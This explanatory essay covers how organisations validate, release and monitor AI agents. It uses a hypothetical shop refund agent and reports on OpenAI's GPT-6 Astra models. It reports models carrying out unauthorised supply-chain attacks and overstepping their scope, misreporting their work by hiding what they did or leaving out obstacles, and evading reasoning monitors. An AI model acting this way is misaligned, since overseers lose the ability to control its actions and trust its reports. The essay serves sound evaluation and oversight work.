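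The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite order in other tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks plant malicious code in software that others rely on. In some tests GPT-6 Astra continued even after the testers told it that anything not on their list was out of scope.

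Both results may be correct, because the tasks differed. The Institute tested without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. But neither test supports a general claim that the model stays within its authority, and a buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would have missed a serious warning. A result of 0% also needs to be reported with the number of runs, since no failures in 50 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of 6%.

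The reader should check whether the developer chose the criteria before seeing the results. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased against Black defendants because its false positive rate differed by race. The tool's developer replied that it was fair because its scores were calibrated across groups. Analysts can reach either conclusion from the same data, depending on which definition of fairness they choose.

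A good report also lists what the testers left out. For the refund agent, this might include the Christmas peak and customers who write again after a refusal. Beside each gap, the testers should note what would limit the damage if the agent failed there, such as the €200 ceiling or a clerk's review. Nobody can test everything, so a report that lists no gaps is less trustworthy than one that lists some.

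It also matters who ran the tests, who chose the tasks, and whether the testers could publish an unwelcome result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for alignment tests by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, so readers can distinguish them from the company's own tests. Testers also make mistakes. OpenAI (2026) records in the card's change log that on 22 September, 19 days after the model's release, it corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the evaluations. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, but anyone who relied on the original figures needed to see it, so a buyer should check for later versions of a report.

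Finally, someone has to accept the failures that remain. The release decision should state who accepts them, how many are acceptable and what they cost, as in "The head of customer service accepts up to ten wrong payments a day, at a cost of €1,500." A test result such as "two wrong payments in 6,300 requests" does not include this. The person who signs should be responsible for that cost and should not be the developer whose launch date depends on the signature.

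### A prototype for third-party assurance

Organisations that lack the staff for this could hire an outsider, and Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a procedure for one. They define a third party as someone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. They also distinguish assurance from an audit. In their usage, an audit judges a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, while assurance also examines how people built and run it, starts earlier, and aims to improve it. Their prototype has four parts:

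- a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life;
- interview questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people the system affects;
- a "maturity matrix", which describes good practice at each stage and lets the assessor rate both the process and its results;
- a template for the final report, including recommendations.

The interviews could reveal faults that no test of the agent would. For example, the shop's developers may believe that clerks read every large refund, while the clerks believe they need to read only those the agent has flagged.

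Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems: a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the method works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They learned that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

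This evidence is encouraging but limited. Kim and colleagues applied their own method, and the six experts judged how usable and effective it seemed without running an assessment themselves. The researchers accept that a one-off audit might find similar problems, but argue that a standard procedure also makes systems comparable. They don't try to show that a better process causes better outcomes, which would take long studies in several fields.

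### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers rarely announce that test results have stopped a planned release, but OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026. It had planned to launch the model that October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

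According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and still keep it within its permissions. The refund agent has the same problem on a small scale, since an agent that keeps retrying until a payment goes through will finish more refunds but pay more of them twice. This is a good reason to set a separate limit for each kind of failure, because in a combined score the model's greater persistence could have offset its unauthorised actions.

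The announcement came days after OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models because one had reached the internet. Mint reports that this was a different model, so the pause doesn't explain the decision.

OpenAI said it would investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI had resumed training by that date, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

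The new card, as thezvi quotes it, says that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had therefore released a model with a weakness in reporting, an area where GPT-6.1 had also fallen short. The company also changed which high-risk requests the two models refuse, because they had become easier to jailbreak.

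OpenAI may well have had good reasons to treat the two models differently. But the press reports on GPT-6.1 don't give failure rates, pass marks or the cause of the problem. Outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short, whether GPT-6.2 reports its work more honestly, or whether OpenAI set the pass marks before it saw the results.

### Releasing early or proving more first

People who favour early release in small steps argue that some faults appear only in use, and the evidence supports this claim. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-4) cites cases in which models did not perform as expected in use despite very thorough testing. Delay also does harm. If clerks decide 3% of refund requests wrongly and the agent only 1.6%, each extra day of testing means 140 more wrong decisions.

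Others want stronger proof first because some harms can't be undone. If a shop's agent reveals a customer's address to her violent former husband, the shop can't fix that later the way it can repay a customer it wrongly refused. Releasing the model to a small share of users can still be dangerous, because one capable attacker among them may be enough to cause harm. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that developers have to correct a live system too quickly to fully retrain the model. Customers in a 1% release also usually haven't agreed to take part in a test.

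Much of this disagreement goes away if the shop decides separately for each kind of failure. Small steps work for faults that are common, soon noticed and cheap to reverse, which describes most wrong refund decisions. They work badly for data leaks, because even if the agent leaked details ten times as often as the limit allows, there is a 74% chance that 3,000 requests would reveal no leak. The shop should therefore deal with leaks before any release, by controlling which records the agent can open, and use the staged release to learn about the agent's decisions.

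The choice is harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, who can't list everything that users will do with it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. A limited release that lasts only days can reveal common and obvious faults, but not those that take weeks to appear.

### Changes that call for new validation

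A validation applies to the system and conditions the testers examined. When either changes, the shop should check each result in its validation report to see whether the change could have made it untrue.

| Change | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the model | All of them, including the grader's calibration |
| Prompt | A new sentence about furniture returns | Furniture requests, a random sample of all requests, core scenarios, prompt injection |
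| Tools | The agent can now book a courier | Scenarios and attacks that involve the courier, permission limits |
| Data | A new returns policy | Requests that the policy affects, output checks that use it |
| Users | The shop advertises in Poland | A fresh random sample, with results by language |
| Threats | Researchers publish a new type of attack | Security tests on the complete system |

Even a short change to the prompt needs many tests, because adding a sentence about furniture may change how a language model handles other requests. Changing the model requires the most testing. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for an October update of two released models, again covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, hallucinations and alignment. OpenAI had published safety information on the same two models 15 days earlier. A deployer whose validation takes a month could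 not keep up with updates at that pace, so it should ask its supplier to keep the old version available while it tests the new one.

The shop can save a good deal of work by giving the same 3,000 recent requests to the old agent and the new one, and having clerks read only the cases where the decisions differ. Suppose there are 60 such cases, and the old agent was wrong in 35 and the new one in 20. The new agent then makes 15 fewer wrong decisions, which lowers the error rate by 0.5 points. If the old error rate was 1.6%, the new one is about 1.1%. At three minutes a pair, the clerks need three hours instead of the 150 it would take to read all 3,000. The shop should also run the old agent twice on the same requests, since some decisions will differ by chance even when nothing has changed.

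### The difficulties of monitoring

Some changes are unannounced, so the shop has to keep measuring after release. Rao and colleagues organise this work into six questions: whether the system still functions as intended, runs reliably, serves the people who use it, resists attacks, complies with the rules, and has good effects on a large scale. They draw on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report records the difficulties these people described but doesn't measure how common or serious each one is.

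The general difficulties include a lack of trusted methods and tools, the pace of change, weak incentives and a shortage of qualified staff. Companies also share too little information about their data, model components and incidents. In the refund agent's case, the supplier may learn of a fault from another customer and not tell the shop, while the shop can see a wrong refund without knowing that the supplier has changed the model.

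Rao and colleagues also list difficulties specific to particular kinds of monitoring, such as detecting drift (a gradual change in inputs or performance), keeping logs across many connected systems, capturing how people and AI influence each other, and identifying deceptive behaviour. Deceptive behaviour may be getting harder to identify. Developers often monitor agents by reading their written reasoning, and according to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

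Who should monitor, how often, and how much a program can do without a person are still open questions. The shop can partly work out how often with simple arithmetic. Suppose clerks mark 200 random requests a week, which takes ten hours, and raise an alarm if they find nine or more wrong decisions. At the tolerable error rate of 2%, this causes about one false alarm a year. If the rate doubles to 4%, the alarm has a 40% chance of going off each week, so it takes about two and a half weeks on average. By then the agent will have made around 3,500 more wrong decisions than the limit allows. Marking 400 requests a week, with the alarm set at 15 wrong decisions, reduces the average delay to about a week and a half.

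Such samples are no use for detecting wrong payments, because at the limit of 1 in 1,000 the clerks would find only about one every five weeks. A program that compares every payment with its order each night could detect double payments and wrong amounts by the next morning.
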